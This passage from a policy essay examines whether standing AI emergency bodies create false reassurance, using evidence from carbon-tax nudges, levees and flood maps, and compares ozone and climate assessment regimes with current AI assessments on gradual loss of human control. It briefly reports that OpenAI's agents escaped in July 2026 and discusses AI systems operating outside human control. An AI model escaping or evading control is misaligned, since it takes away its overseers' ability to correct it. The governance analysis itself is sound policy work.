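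Records of small failures are useful because a fifth outage makes a stronger case for action when someone can describe the previous four. Keeping them takes a few analysts who cannot be reassigned during emergencies, similar to the protected prevention budgets Sahoo proposes, which crisis response cannot touch. DeLeo and colleagues found that a long crisis can open several windows for policy change, so a body that finished its draft rule too late for the first outage could introduce it at the next.

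## Whether standing emergency bodies create false reassurance

A government can also cite a crisis body when asked about other AI risks. Suppose that in the imaginary ministry's fourth year, a member of parliament asks whether officials could still do their jobs without AI. The minister truthfully replies that the country has joined an international channel for AI incidents and staffs its contact point day and night, which doesn't answer the question. If the member is satisfied with this reply, the channel has caused false reassurance, a belief that somebody is handling a danger that the institution does not address.

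False reassurance from a standing emergency body could do harm in four ways. The public may relax and stop asking for stronger measures. Politicians may use the body's existence to justify refusing to do more. Money and expertise may go to sudden scenarios at the expense of slow ones. Governments may also assume that nothing is wrong because the body's emergency channel is silent. These effects can occur separately. For example, most voters will never have heard of the channel and so can't be reassured by it, but the officials who run it can. Each effect would also leave different evidence.

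| Route | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The public relaxes | People who learn about the body, in an experiment that picks them at random, support costly measures against slow risks less than people who don't |
| Politicians gain cover | Ministers cite the body when they reject such measures, and reject them more often than ministers in similar countries without one |
| Money and expertise move | Budgets and staff for slow risks shrink after the body opens, although total spending on AI risk does not |
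| Silence passes for safety | Officials who receive no alerts rate their country's dependence on AI as low, although nobody has measured it |

No published study appears to have tested any of the four on an AI institution. The closest evidence comes from climate policy, flood defence and road safety, along with a few surveys about AI.

### Small measures and support for larger ones

Six American experiments published in 2019 come closest to testing the first route. Participants considered a $40 tax on each ton of carbon emissions and a "nudge", a policy that steers people without restricting their choices, which would enroll households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. The nudge would cut emissions far less than the tax but cost people almost nothing.

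In the first experiment, 70% of participants supported the carbon tax when it was the only policy on offer, and 55% did when they could also choose the nudge, even though they were free to choose both. In a repeat with about 400 people, the drop was smaller, from 72% to 63%, and just short of statistical significance. In another experiment, which stressed what the tax would cost households, support fell from 45% to 26%. The nudge reduced support for the tax only when it addressed the same problem. A nudge towards retirement saving left support unchanged, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

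The researchers also surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on public policy. Support for the tax was about 17 points lower among those who considered the nudge first. This result is more relevant to a crisis body than the results for the general public, because officials are most likely to know that the body exists. However, all the choices were hypothetical, and nobody in the experiments had to defend a vote to constituents.

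People may also relax because of what they have done themselves. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity, and the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there. Half of them received a checklist on which to mark the energy-saving steps they had taken. Stanford University's *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (2017) reports that this half was about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax than people who received no checklist. When Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it, those who ticked the most boxes turned most sharply against the tax. A list with one very easy action had no effect. Werfel's explanation is that the checklist made people feel they had done enough.

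The psychologist Elke Weber had earlier named a similar habit "single-action bias". American farmers who worried about climate change tended to adjust how they grew their crops, how they sold them, or what they asked of the government, but they rarely did more than one of these, although a combination would have protected them better. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) adds a more recent farming example, in which thinking about cheap ways to cut emissions lowered support for national climate policy.

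Other researchers have looked for this crowding-out and not found it. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, ran two experiments, one with 303 Iranian and 308 Australian students and one with about 620 members of the Australian public. Participants rated sets of climate measures made up mostly or entirely of either lifestyle changes or government policies. Their support for government policies was much the same whichever set they saw. Ghasemi and colleagues cite several earlier studies with similar results, including one in which people who ate less red meat for environmental reasons were as likely as others to donate to an environmental group. However, among the Australian public, people who reported encountering more individual measures in daily life supported climate policy slightly less. That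 correlation can't show which caused which.

The studies may disagree because their participants did different things. In the nudge experiments, they could adopt the small measure, and in Japan they recorded steps they had already taken. Ghasemi and colleagues only asked people to rate measures. Believing that a solution is already in place may therefore do harm that merely hearing about one does not. A crisis body would pose this risk, since governments announce it as a step already taken.

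*Moderating spillover* (2021) reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour lowered support for a policy only when the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals and people had not connected their behaviour with their values. When they made that connection, support rose. The costs of measures against a gradual loss of control would often appear to fall on individuals. If a ministry has to keep giving work to human drafters or have people decide some claims by hand, claimants wait longer and taxpayers pay more. If people believe the authorities already have AI under control, their support for such measures could therefore fall more than their support for a rule whose costs fell on AI companies.

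### Building behind the levee

Reassurance can also change what people do, and flood defences are the standard example. In 1964, engineers built levees around Char Jabbar, a village in Bangladesh, and many people moved in behind them. A cyclone in November 1970 sent water over the levees and killed about 6,000 people. Researchers call this the levee effect. Defences stop the small, frequent floods, so people build on land that now seems safe, and more of them are there when a rare flood gets through.

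Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, looked for the effect along the Jamuna River, where a levee has protected only the western bank since the 1960s. In one pair of districts they compared, population density grew by 22 people per square kilometre a year on the protected side and by 10 on the other. A record flood in 2017 covered similar shares of the protected and unprotected rural areas they studied, but it killed 3 people per 100,000 in the protected area and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected one.

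The evidence on settlement is much stronger than the evidence on deaths. The protected rural area had about 111,000 inhabitants and the unprotected one about 146,000, so the 2017 death rates imply roughly three deaths in the protected area and one or two in the unprotected one. A single capsized boat could reverse the comparison. Ferdous and colleagues also urge caution because literacy and access to electricity differed between the places they studied. They add that the protected areas suffer less damage in ordinary years and have grown richer, so the 2017 deaths reflect only a small part of the levee's effects.

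Levees really do stop small floods, so the levee effect doesn't require anyone to be misled about them. A crisis body that worked well could have the same effect on AI. If governments quickly contained faulty models and warned one another of stolen ones, hospitals and ministries would have better reason to trust AI and would hand more work to it. Dependence would then grow faster even though nobody had been misled about incidents, and the imaginary ministry might reach its fifth-year position in three years.

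Evidence is mixed on how far people offset protection by taking more risks. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a paper on safety measures for language models, reviews the case that they do so a great deal. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers offset some of the benefit of compulsory safety equipment by driving more aggressively, and a 2004 study associated helmet rules in youth ice hockey with rougher play. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982, proposing that people keep to a target level of risk and so take more chances when they are made safer. If that were generally true, no safety measure would achieve much. But when the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat-belt laws across American states in 2003, they found no significant sign that belts made drivers careless, and the laws saved lives. Drivers' habits probably change less than a region's settlement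 pattern, which can shift over decades as new people arrive. Dependence on AI is more like settlement than driving, because each contract and each retirement makes the next one easier.

### Cover for politicians

In the 1960s, the political scientist Murray Edelman gave the classic account of political cover, arguing that many regulatory laws work mainly as symbols. The worried public takes such a law as a sign that the government has dealt with the problem and goes quiet, while the organised interests that the law was supposed to restrain continue to get most of what they want. Edelman did not think this required cynical officials, since a symbol can also reassure the people who create it.

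*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) applies a similar idea to organisations that use AI. It proposes that regulatory pressure leads them to add visible structures, such as ethics committees and audit procedures, without a matching increase in control over what they deploy. One example is an advisory committee that can't veto a decision. The hypothesis is untested, but it fits the arrangements governments have made with each other so far. The Paris Call has no deadlines, and the US-China channel has no published definition of an incident.

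Opponents of regulation may deliberately promote small measures in its place. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, behavioural scientists who had worked on nudges, came to see the approach as a mistake. In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, they argue that small fixes aimed at individuals draw support away from changes to the system, and that corporate opponents of such changes have long encouraged this. Campaigns about personal carbon footprints are one example. An AI company could similarly praise an incident hotline while lobbying against limits on automation. The available examples are ambiguous. After its agents escaped in July 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules based on what models can do, but this doesn't show how a company would respond to a proposal that reduced its sales.

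Survey evidence gives little sign that the UK's AI Safety Institute has reassured the British public. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of 3,513 UK residents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. The government founded the AI Safety Institute between the two surveys, with a good deal of publicity. If it had satisfied people, the demand for laws should have fallen. Much else changed over the same period, including the spread of chatbots, so the comparison is evidence only against a large effect. Laws could also create false reassurance if they made people more comfortable without reducing the danger.

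The effect of a standing emergency body on public support for AI regulation may depend on whom people credit with the reassurance. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a nationally representative American survey from 2023, found that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of regulating AI, while those who trusted AI companies more were less supportive. A crisis body that increased trust in government might thus increase the demand for rules, and one that companies ran or dominated might reduce it. That is a guess from a correlation, which could also arise because people who already favour government action trust governments more.

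### Where the money and the experts go

Britain's institute is also the closest thing to a case study of the third route. The government set it up in November 2023 to test advanced models before release, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this as a narrowing from broad AI safety to national security, and argues that it put civil society's concerns out of scope. In its research agenda, the institute says it studies the most serious emerging risks, "including cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse". Most of these risks would appear as incidents.

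The institute still does other work. It helped choose 20 outside projects on safety, security and resilience from a shortlist of 82, and one strand of that work looks for ways to make AI systems' decisions safer. The name change was also a deliberate choice by ministers, so it doesn't show that emergencies drew staff away from slower problems. Showing that would require following the same analysts and budget lines over several years and comparing them with those in a country that had built no such institute.

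Critics have worried for years that attention to catastrophic AI risk similarly diverts attention from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on individuals in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. People read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more. Concern about one danger, at least, does not seem to reduce concern about another.

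Budgets are closer to a fixed sum than public concern is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, notes that the result of the headline experiments leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The experiments are also a poor guide to how a hotline affects public concern, because headlines about catastrophe frighten readers, whereas the announcement of a hotline is meant to calm them. The experiments are better evidence that a body which published alarming findings would not crowd out concern about other AI harms.

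### What a quiet channel means

An incident channel may receive no reports because there were no incidents, because nobody detected them, or because a government detected one and decided not to report it. In a slow loss of control, the harm may also be growing but fall outside the definition of an incident. A minister who reads "no alerts this year" in a briefing can't tell which of these is true. Financial supervisors were similarly calm about banks before 2008.

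American flood maps show how people can mistake an official boundary for the limit of the danger. The Federal Emergency Management Agency maps the land with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year. Owners inside the line face insurance requirements and building restrictions that don't apply outside it, although floods regularly cross it. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,330 counties and found that 24% of all developed land in 2019 lay outside the line but within 250 metres of it. Buildings and other development covered 15% of that strip, compared with 6% of the land inside the line and 4% of the land more than two kilometres beyond it.

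Sanchez and colleagues read this as a sign that the maps encourage building just outside the mapped zone, but their own growth figures make that doubtful. Between 2001 and 2019, the developed area grew by 18% in the nearest strip and by 17% to 20% in the strips farther out. If the line attracted builders, the nearest strip should have grown faster. American towns also grew up beside rivers long before anyone mapped the floods, which would produce the same concentration. The maps therefore show that many people live just beyond an official line, where they may never hear that they are at risk, but not that the line is the reason they live there.

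### When reassurance cancels the benefit

Some false reassurance would be acceptable if a crisis body prevented catastrophes. How much depends on the size of the risks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the body cuts the chance of a sudden AI catastrophe by a fifth, from 5% to 4%. If its existence also makes people complacent enough to raise the chance of an irreversible slow loss of control by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, the increase cancels out the reduction.

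Let S be the sudden risk, G the slow risk, r the proportion by which the body cuts the sudden risk and c the proportion by which complacency raises the slow one. The body does net good only if r × S is greater than c × G, and it breaks even when c = (r × S) / G. This calculation treats the two outcomes as equally bad and adds the two changes in risk. Someone who thinks a slow loss would be only half as bad, perhaps because people under it might live comfortably, can halve G and so tolerate twice as much complacency. If the body's contacts and records also help governments notice slow changes, that benefit reduces c.

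The next table gives the break-even value of c for two imaginary bodies, both facing a 5% sudden risk. The stronger body cuts that risk by a fifth and the weaker one by a twentieth.

| Slow risk | Rise in slow risk that cancels the stronger body's benefit | Rise that cancels the weaker body's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 3.3% | 0.8% |

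Someone who thinks a gradual loss of control is unlikely can largely ignore the complacency that a standing emergency body might cause, at least if the body is effective, but someone who puts the probability at 30% should worry about even very small effects of complacency.

Nobody knows c, but an example shows how large an effect would be needed for it to reach a tenth. Complacency raises the slow risk mainly by making governments less likely to adopt measures against it. Suppose strong laws would halve the slow risk and have a 40% chance of passing. If the overall slow risk is 10%, it must be 12.5% without the laws and 6.25% with them. To raise the overall figure to 11%, the crisis body would have to cut the laws' chance of passing from 40% to 24%. That 16-point drop is about as large as the bigger falls in support for the carbon tax. But those falls occurred in surveys, minutes after people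 had read about the alternative, and a real law's prospects depend on much besides public opinion of a hotline. The drop seems too large to expect from an institution that few voters would know about.

The harm is smaller still if governments were unlikely to act anyway. If they had only a 5% chance of passing the laws, losing that chance entirely would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the slow risk. Reassurance can only prevent action that people would otherwise have demanded and obtained, so it would do the most harm in a country where a serious law was close to passing.

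A weak crisis body is a greater worry than a strong one because it can offer reassurance without much protection. An emergency channel without an agreed definition of an incident may barely reduce the risk of a sudden crisis, yet governments can still publicize it. Even slight complacency would then outweigh the benefit. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a related conclusion with a formal model of the firms that build general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it. Weak rules that bind only the specialists can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rules, while suitable standards for both sides improve safety and performance. The model covers product standards and does not include voters or hotlines, but it also shows how a measure aimed at one part of a problem can change what others do about the rest.

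### Saying what the body does not watch

The last of the carbon-tax experiments also tested a remedy. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first. Another group also considered the nudge first, but read that it would have little effect on total emissions. Their support for the tax was 72%, and their support for the nudge did not fall significantly. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) similarly advises people who design such measures to state the real effect and present the measure as one step towards a larger goal.

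A crisis body could do the same by publishing a one-page statement of what it does not watch with every annual report. For the US-China channel, the statement might explain that the channel carries alerts about incidents involving AI models, that neither government uses it to track jobs, public opinion or officials' ability to work without AI, and that a year without alerts is no evidence about any of these. The statement would probably have less effect than the correction in the experiment, which people read just before they chose, so it should also appear wherever ministers cite the body, such as in replies to parliament.

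An emergency body's name can also create false reassurance. A nudge on retirement saving did not reduce support for a carbon tax because people saw the two as separate problems, but an "AI safety centre" or a "loss of control hotline" sounds as if it covers everything. A dull, exact name such as "AI incident notification office" would make it easier to ask who handles the rest.

The flood maps help keep readers from mistaking missing information for safety. The agency marks land as having a significant or minimal risk, and labels places it hasn't mapped "undetermined". A crisis body's yearly summary could use a similar label for countries and sectors that nobody has assessed, and keep it separate from "no incidents reported". In the ministry's case, the accurate entry for all five years would be "undetermined".

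A disclaimer does little to stop a minister from using the body as political cover, because the minister can leave the disclaimer out. It would help more if, when founding the body, governments named the office responsible for the problems it excludes, even if that office belonged to another organisation. The member of parliament who asked about the ministry would then know where to send the next question, and if no such office existed, the minister would have to admit it.

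## Regular scientific assessment: the ozone panels and the IPCC

Governments have set up permanent bodies to assess two problems that build up over decades, the thinning of the ozone layer and the warming of the climate. Both use periodic assessment, which means they review the evidence on a fixed schedule. Nobody in the imaginary ministry would have to identify an event before such a review began, because the experts would meet anyway and compare the present with a date years earlier. The two bodies have very different records, however, because countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the ozone treaties control, while yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since the first climate assessment in 1990.

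### How governments tighten the ozone limits

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then widely used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would rise and release chlorine that destroys ozone. No single spray can did measurable harm. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, the damage would continue long after people stopped using them.

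Governments first responded with the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed them to research, observation and exchange of information. It set no concrete controls on the chemicals, as the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) acknowledges on its *Vienna Convention* page. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrialised countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Later CFC limits are percentages of this 1986 baseline.

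Article 6 of the protocol requires the parties to review these limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. At least a year before each review, they must convene panels of experts, who have a year to report. UNEP began with four panels in 1988 and later merged two of them, according to its history of the *Assessment Panels*. The remaining three cover the ozone layer, the effects of ultraviolet light on health and nature, and the cost and availability of substitutes. The scientists settle the wording themselves. For the 2026 assessment, the timetable published by NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, set outside review from April, a meeting on the summary in July, and the full report for 31 December.

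The parties can then tighten the limits under Article 2. The treaty's secretariat circulates a proposed cut at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the cut, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit normally takes effect six months after official notice. It binds every party, even one that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. The parties have always agreed by consensus, but each negotiates knowing that the others could outvote it.

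This shortcut, called an adjustment, applies only to chemicals already on the protocol's list. To add a chemical, the parties have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

### From assessment to tighter limits, 1988 to 1991

The first round began before the protocol was in force. UNEP set up the panels in October 1988, and they had draft conclusions by July 1989. Mostafa Tolba, then head of UNEP, passed these to governments in UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989). The panels confirmed that CFCs were a major cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, which removed about half the region's ozone each southern spring. Winter ozone over northern latitudes had fallen by 2% to 6% between 1969 and 1986. Even if every country obeyed the protocol, Antarctic ozone might never recover.

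The panels also reported that industry could cut the listed CFCs by 95% to 98% by 2000, and the economists did not expect the cost to be prohibitive if richer countries helped poorer ones pay. Tolba warned that each year's delay might add a decade to the recovery. He acknowledged that the forecasts were uncertain, but argued that not knowing how the atmosphere would respond was a reason to stop altering it. He recommended a 95% cut by 2000 and a complete phase-out by 2005.

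The parties tightened the limits when they met in London in June 1990. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Marine Mammal Commission, 1990) limits each country's use of the main CFCs to 50% of the 1986 level from 1995, 15% from 1997 and zero from 2000. Developing countries could delay for ten years. The new limits took effect on 7 March 1991, 29 months after UNEP had set up the panels.

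The parties also agreed in the London text to review the schedule in 1992 in order to speed it up. They did so in Copenhagen that November, moving the end of CFC use in industrialised countries forward to 1996. About five years earlier, they had promised only to halve CFC use. The changes bound all parties from September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

Under Article 2, the parties "may decide" to tighten the limits after an assessment, so they could have read the panels' reports and done nothing. But they had to hold the review, and they had an easy way to act on it.

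### The ozone hole as a sudden discovery

A focusing event helped the ozone regime. In May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in Nature that spring ozone above their station at Halley Bay had dropped by about a third.

But the ozone loss had been under way for about a decade. The survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the late 1950s, mostly with unremarkable results, and it could announce a sudden discovery only because it had those earlier readings. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. Encouragingly for efforts to address a slow loss of human control, this suggests that routine measurement can produce the kind of event that moves politicians.

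The discovery's influence on the 1987 protocol is disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the delegates set the hole aside because nobody had yet established its cause. That is probably true of the formal talks, though the delegates had presumably read about the hole in the newspapers. The hole more clearly influenced the London limits, since Tolba put it first among the new findings and used it to show that the existing limits were too weak. It is therefore impossible to say whether scheduled assessment alone would have persuaded governments to end CFC use so quickly.

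Scheduled assessment has a clearer advantage in interpreting year-to-year changes in the ozone hole. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, and ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles. An alarm tied to yearly size would have gone off in 2026 but not in 2025, although the underlying trend had changed little. NOAA (2026) attributed the larger loss to weather and considered the long-term recovery still on track. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), which draws on the panels' 2022 assessment, reports that if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

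### CFC-11, the gas that nobody reported

The quality of an assessment depends on the data behind it. Parties to the Montreal Protocol report how much of each chemical they make and use, and since 2006 they had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed in Nature that those reports could not be complete.

The evidence came from air samples taken at remote stations around the world. When people stop emitting a long-lived gas, its concentration falls at a predictable rate. The concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. Leaks from old foam were too small to explain the change. As the decline slowed, the gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres widened by 50%, which pointed to a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11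 had also begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases.

Montzka and colleagues estimated from these measurements that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. They said that changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise. The rest suggested that somebody was making the gas in breach of the treaty.

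Remote stations could show that emissions had risen but not exactly where. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan that often lie downwind of China and measure the air many times a day. By combining the readings with models of the winds, they calculated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. They found no significant increase elsewhere, but few other regions had stations close enough to detect one.

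The exposure seems to have worked. Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and Montzka and colleagues later reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their earlier level. Still, the extra emissions had continued for about five years before anyone published the evidence, even though the treaty had better monitoring than almost any other.

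Scientists caught the breach because CFC-11, like nuclear fallout, drifts into air that other countries can sample. Human influence over a government leaves no such trace, so what states report about it would have to be checked in other ways. The atmospheric evidence is also at risk. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing as the monitoring network shrank, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Governments can easily lose interest in monitoring when the results are consistently good.

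### The IPCC

WMO and UNEP founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, the same year UNEP set up the ozone panels. The IPCC has published six full assessments, at intervals of five to nine years. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. For the latest physical science volume, 234 authors reviewed more than 14,000 publications.

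The IPCC's 195 member governments approve the outline, nominate authors and comment on drafts. Their delegates then go through each summary for policymakers line by line and must reach consensus on every sentence, with the authors present to make sure the wording still matches the science. The delegates accept the much longer underlying report as a whole, without debating its text.

Line-by-line approval lets governments remove material from a summary. In Berlin in 2014, they cut material that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary on limiting climate change, although it remained in the full report. But a government that has approved a sentence can hardly dismiss it later as the opinion of activists. The drawback would probably be greater for gradual disempowerment than for climate change, because a summary might have to state that particular governments no longer understood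 their own decisions, and those governments would take part in approving it.

The IPCC has no power over what countries promise. Its findings inform the UN climate negotiations, where decisions need consensus. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments take stock of collective progress every five years, with IPCC reports among the evidence. Each country then sets its own new target, which no other country can tighten. The first stocktake ended in December 2023. New targets were due in February 2025, and only about a dozen of the nearly 200 parties submitted theirs on time.

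Earlier climate treaties did set binding targets, but without an adjustment procedure, updating them could be slow. In December 2012, governments meeting in Doha agreed on new limits under the Kyoto Protocol for 2013 to 2020. Because these limits took the form of an amendment, three-quarters of the parties had to accept them before they could enter into force. They did so on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

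### How much the procedure explains

CFCs were easier to negotiate over than fossil fuels, so the ozone treaties' success should not be credited mainly to their procedure. About a quarter of the world's CFCs came from one company, DuPont, which announced in 1988 that it would stop making them and which stood to profit from substitutes. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and came from thousands of producers, some of them governments.

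A fairer test compares chemicals within the ozone regime, since they all went through the same procedure. The London meeting agreed to end the use of halons, which put out fires, by 2000, but allowed exceptions for essential uses because the panels had warned of more fire damage. Methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to kill pests in soil, was even harder to replace. Industrialised countries agreed to end its use by 2005, but that year the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 baseline, and some Californian strawberry growers kept using the gas until 2016. Countries cut their use of a chemical more slowly when its substitutes were poor, even though the reviews and voting rule were the same.

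The adjustment procedure let the adjustments agreed at London take effect sooner than an amendment would have. The parties also agreed there to control new chemicals, which did require an amendment. That amendment took effect in August 1992, 17 months after the adjustments, and at first only for the countries that had ratified it. If Tolba was right that a year's delay could set recovery back a decade, 17 months was a substantial gain. So the availability of substitutes is probably the main reason governments agreed to end CFC use, and the procedure explains why the agreement took effect quickly and for everyone. The two are partly connected, because the technology panel brought industry engineers into the assessments, and governments learned from their reports which substitutes worked.

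Gradual disempowerment resembles both cases. Like CFCs, advanced AI has few producers. The UN's scientific panel on AI counted 59 notable models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else, and 91% of them came from private companies. But the loss of influence would come from how people use AI, and in its use AI is closer to fossil fuels. More than a billion people use chatbots every week, in nearly every kind of work, and no substitute for the ministry's drafting software offers the same savings without the same dependence. A good procedure alone is therefore unlikely to achieve what it did for ozone.

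### The AI assessments

Two scientific assessments of AI now have an international mandate. Governments commissioned the first after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and the UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The second edition of this assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, appeared in February 2026.

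The other is the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which also set up a yearly meeting of governments and other parties, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the members from more than 2,600 candidates by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States cast one of the two votes against. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

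The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, came close to the idea of gradual disempowerment when it distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising it. But it concentrated on the active kind. The 2026 edition also treats loss of control mainly as AI systems operating outside anyone's control. It judged that the systems then available could not yet do this irreversibly.

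Bengio, Clare and colleagues discuss the slower problem in separate passages on jobs and on human autonomy. They see early signs that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust its output without checking. In one of their examples, doctors in Polish clinics used AI to help spot growths during bowel examinations. When they later worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found a growth was six percentage points lower than before the AI arrived. This resembles the ministry's loss of drafting skills, but the study was observational and covered a few months, and other changes in the clinics might explain part of the drop.

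The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) collected similar evidence. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, but worse on a later test. A version that gave hints instead of answers reduced the harm. On employment, the panel cited a relative decline of about 15% among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, but also Danish data that showed almost no effect. It also cited a scenario of full automation that is much like the prosperous country whose citizens have lost their say. In this scenario, output grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from about 60% towards zero, once machines can do around 80% of tasks.

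The panel's most useful passage for the ministry is about human oversight of AI. The panel found that nobody had yet made this oversight measurable, and that adding a person at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the result. One example is an official who signs decisions in batches. The panel also warned that governance without effective measurement could become symbolic, and noted that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over them.

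But neither assessment combines these findings into a judgement about whether people are losing influence over their societies. The UN panel explains in its list of evidence gaps that existing studies capture snapshots but "not the cumulative trajectory". Its members do not yet understand how millions of individual conversations with AI add up to effects on politics or social cohesion, and they cannot tell whether the number of good jobs will shrink. The panel plans shorter briefs on subjects including AI in legal systems and financial markets, which could provide some of the missing evidence, but it does not list gradual loss of human influence as a separate subject.

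The panel had only a few months to prepare its preliminary report (Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026)), so the gaps are understandable. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the report, he went further, saying that as AI advances without shared rules, governments and people will have "less say" in the outcome (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)). This is a reasonable inference, but it is a politician's, and the panel did not measure any such loss of influence.

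### What happens after a finding

Suppose the UN panel reported in 2027 that officials in 30 countries could no longer draft laws without AI. Its members would present this finding at the second Global Dialogue, planned for New York in May 2027. The Dialogue lasts up to two days, and its two co-chairs would write a summary. They would also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, to feed into a later UN review. No government would have to decide whether to act on the finding, or explain a decision not to.

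The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, followed this pattern. According to IISD (2026), a research institute that covers UN meetings, Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, and participants stressed cooperation based on science. IISD reports no decision on any of these priorities. The International AI Safety Report is even less closely linked to decisions, since it informs a series of summits whose hosts choose the agenda.

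| Assessment | How often | Who settles the summary | What governments must do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone panels | At least every four years | The scientists | Review the limits, which they may then tighten for everyone |
| IPCC | Every five to nine years so far | Governments, line by line | Take stock every five years, then each set its own target |
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly | The chair and the writers | Nothing |
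| UN panel on AI | Yearly | The 40 members | Nothing, though the panel presents its report at the Dialogue |

One advantage of the AI assessments is that they appear more often than every four years. A four-year cycle would be far too slow for AI, and Tolba wanted the option of convening even the ozone panels every two years if the science moved fast.

The UN panel's mandate to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive" is normal. The ozone panels do not set limits either, and the IPCC avoids recommending policies. Scientists who issued orders to governments would soon lose their access to them. The important difference is that the ozone parties had already agreed on a quantity to limit, a baseline and a meeting that had to reconsider the limit. When the panels found that the ozone layer was still thinning, that meeting had to consider whether to tighten the limit. No treaty limits how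 far a government may depend on AI, so the Dialogue has no limit to tighten.

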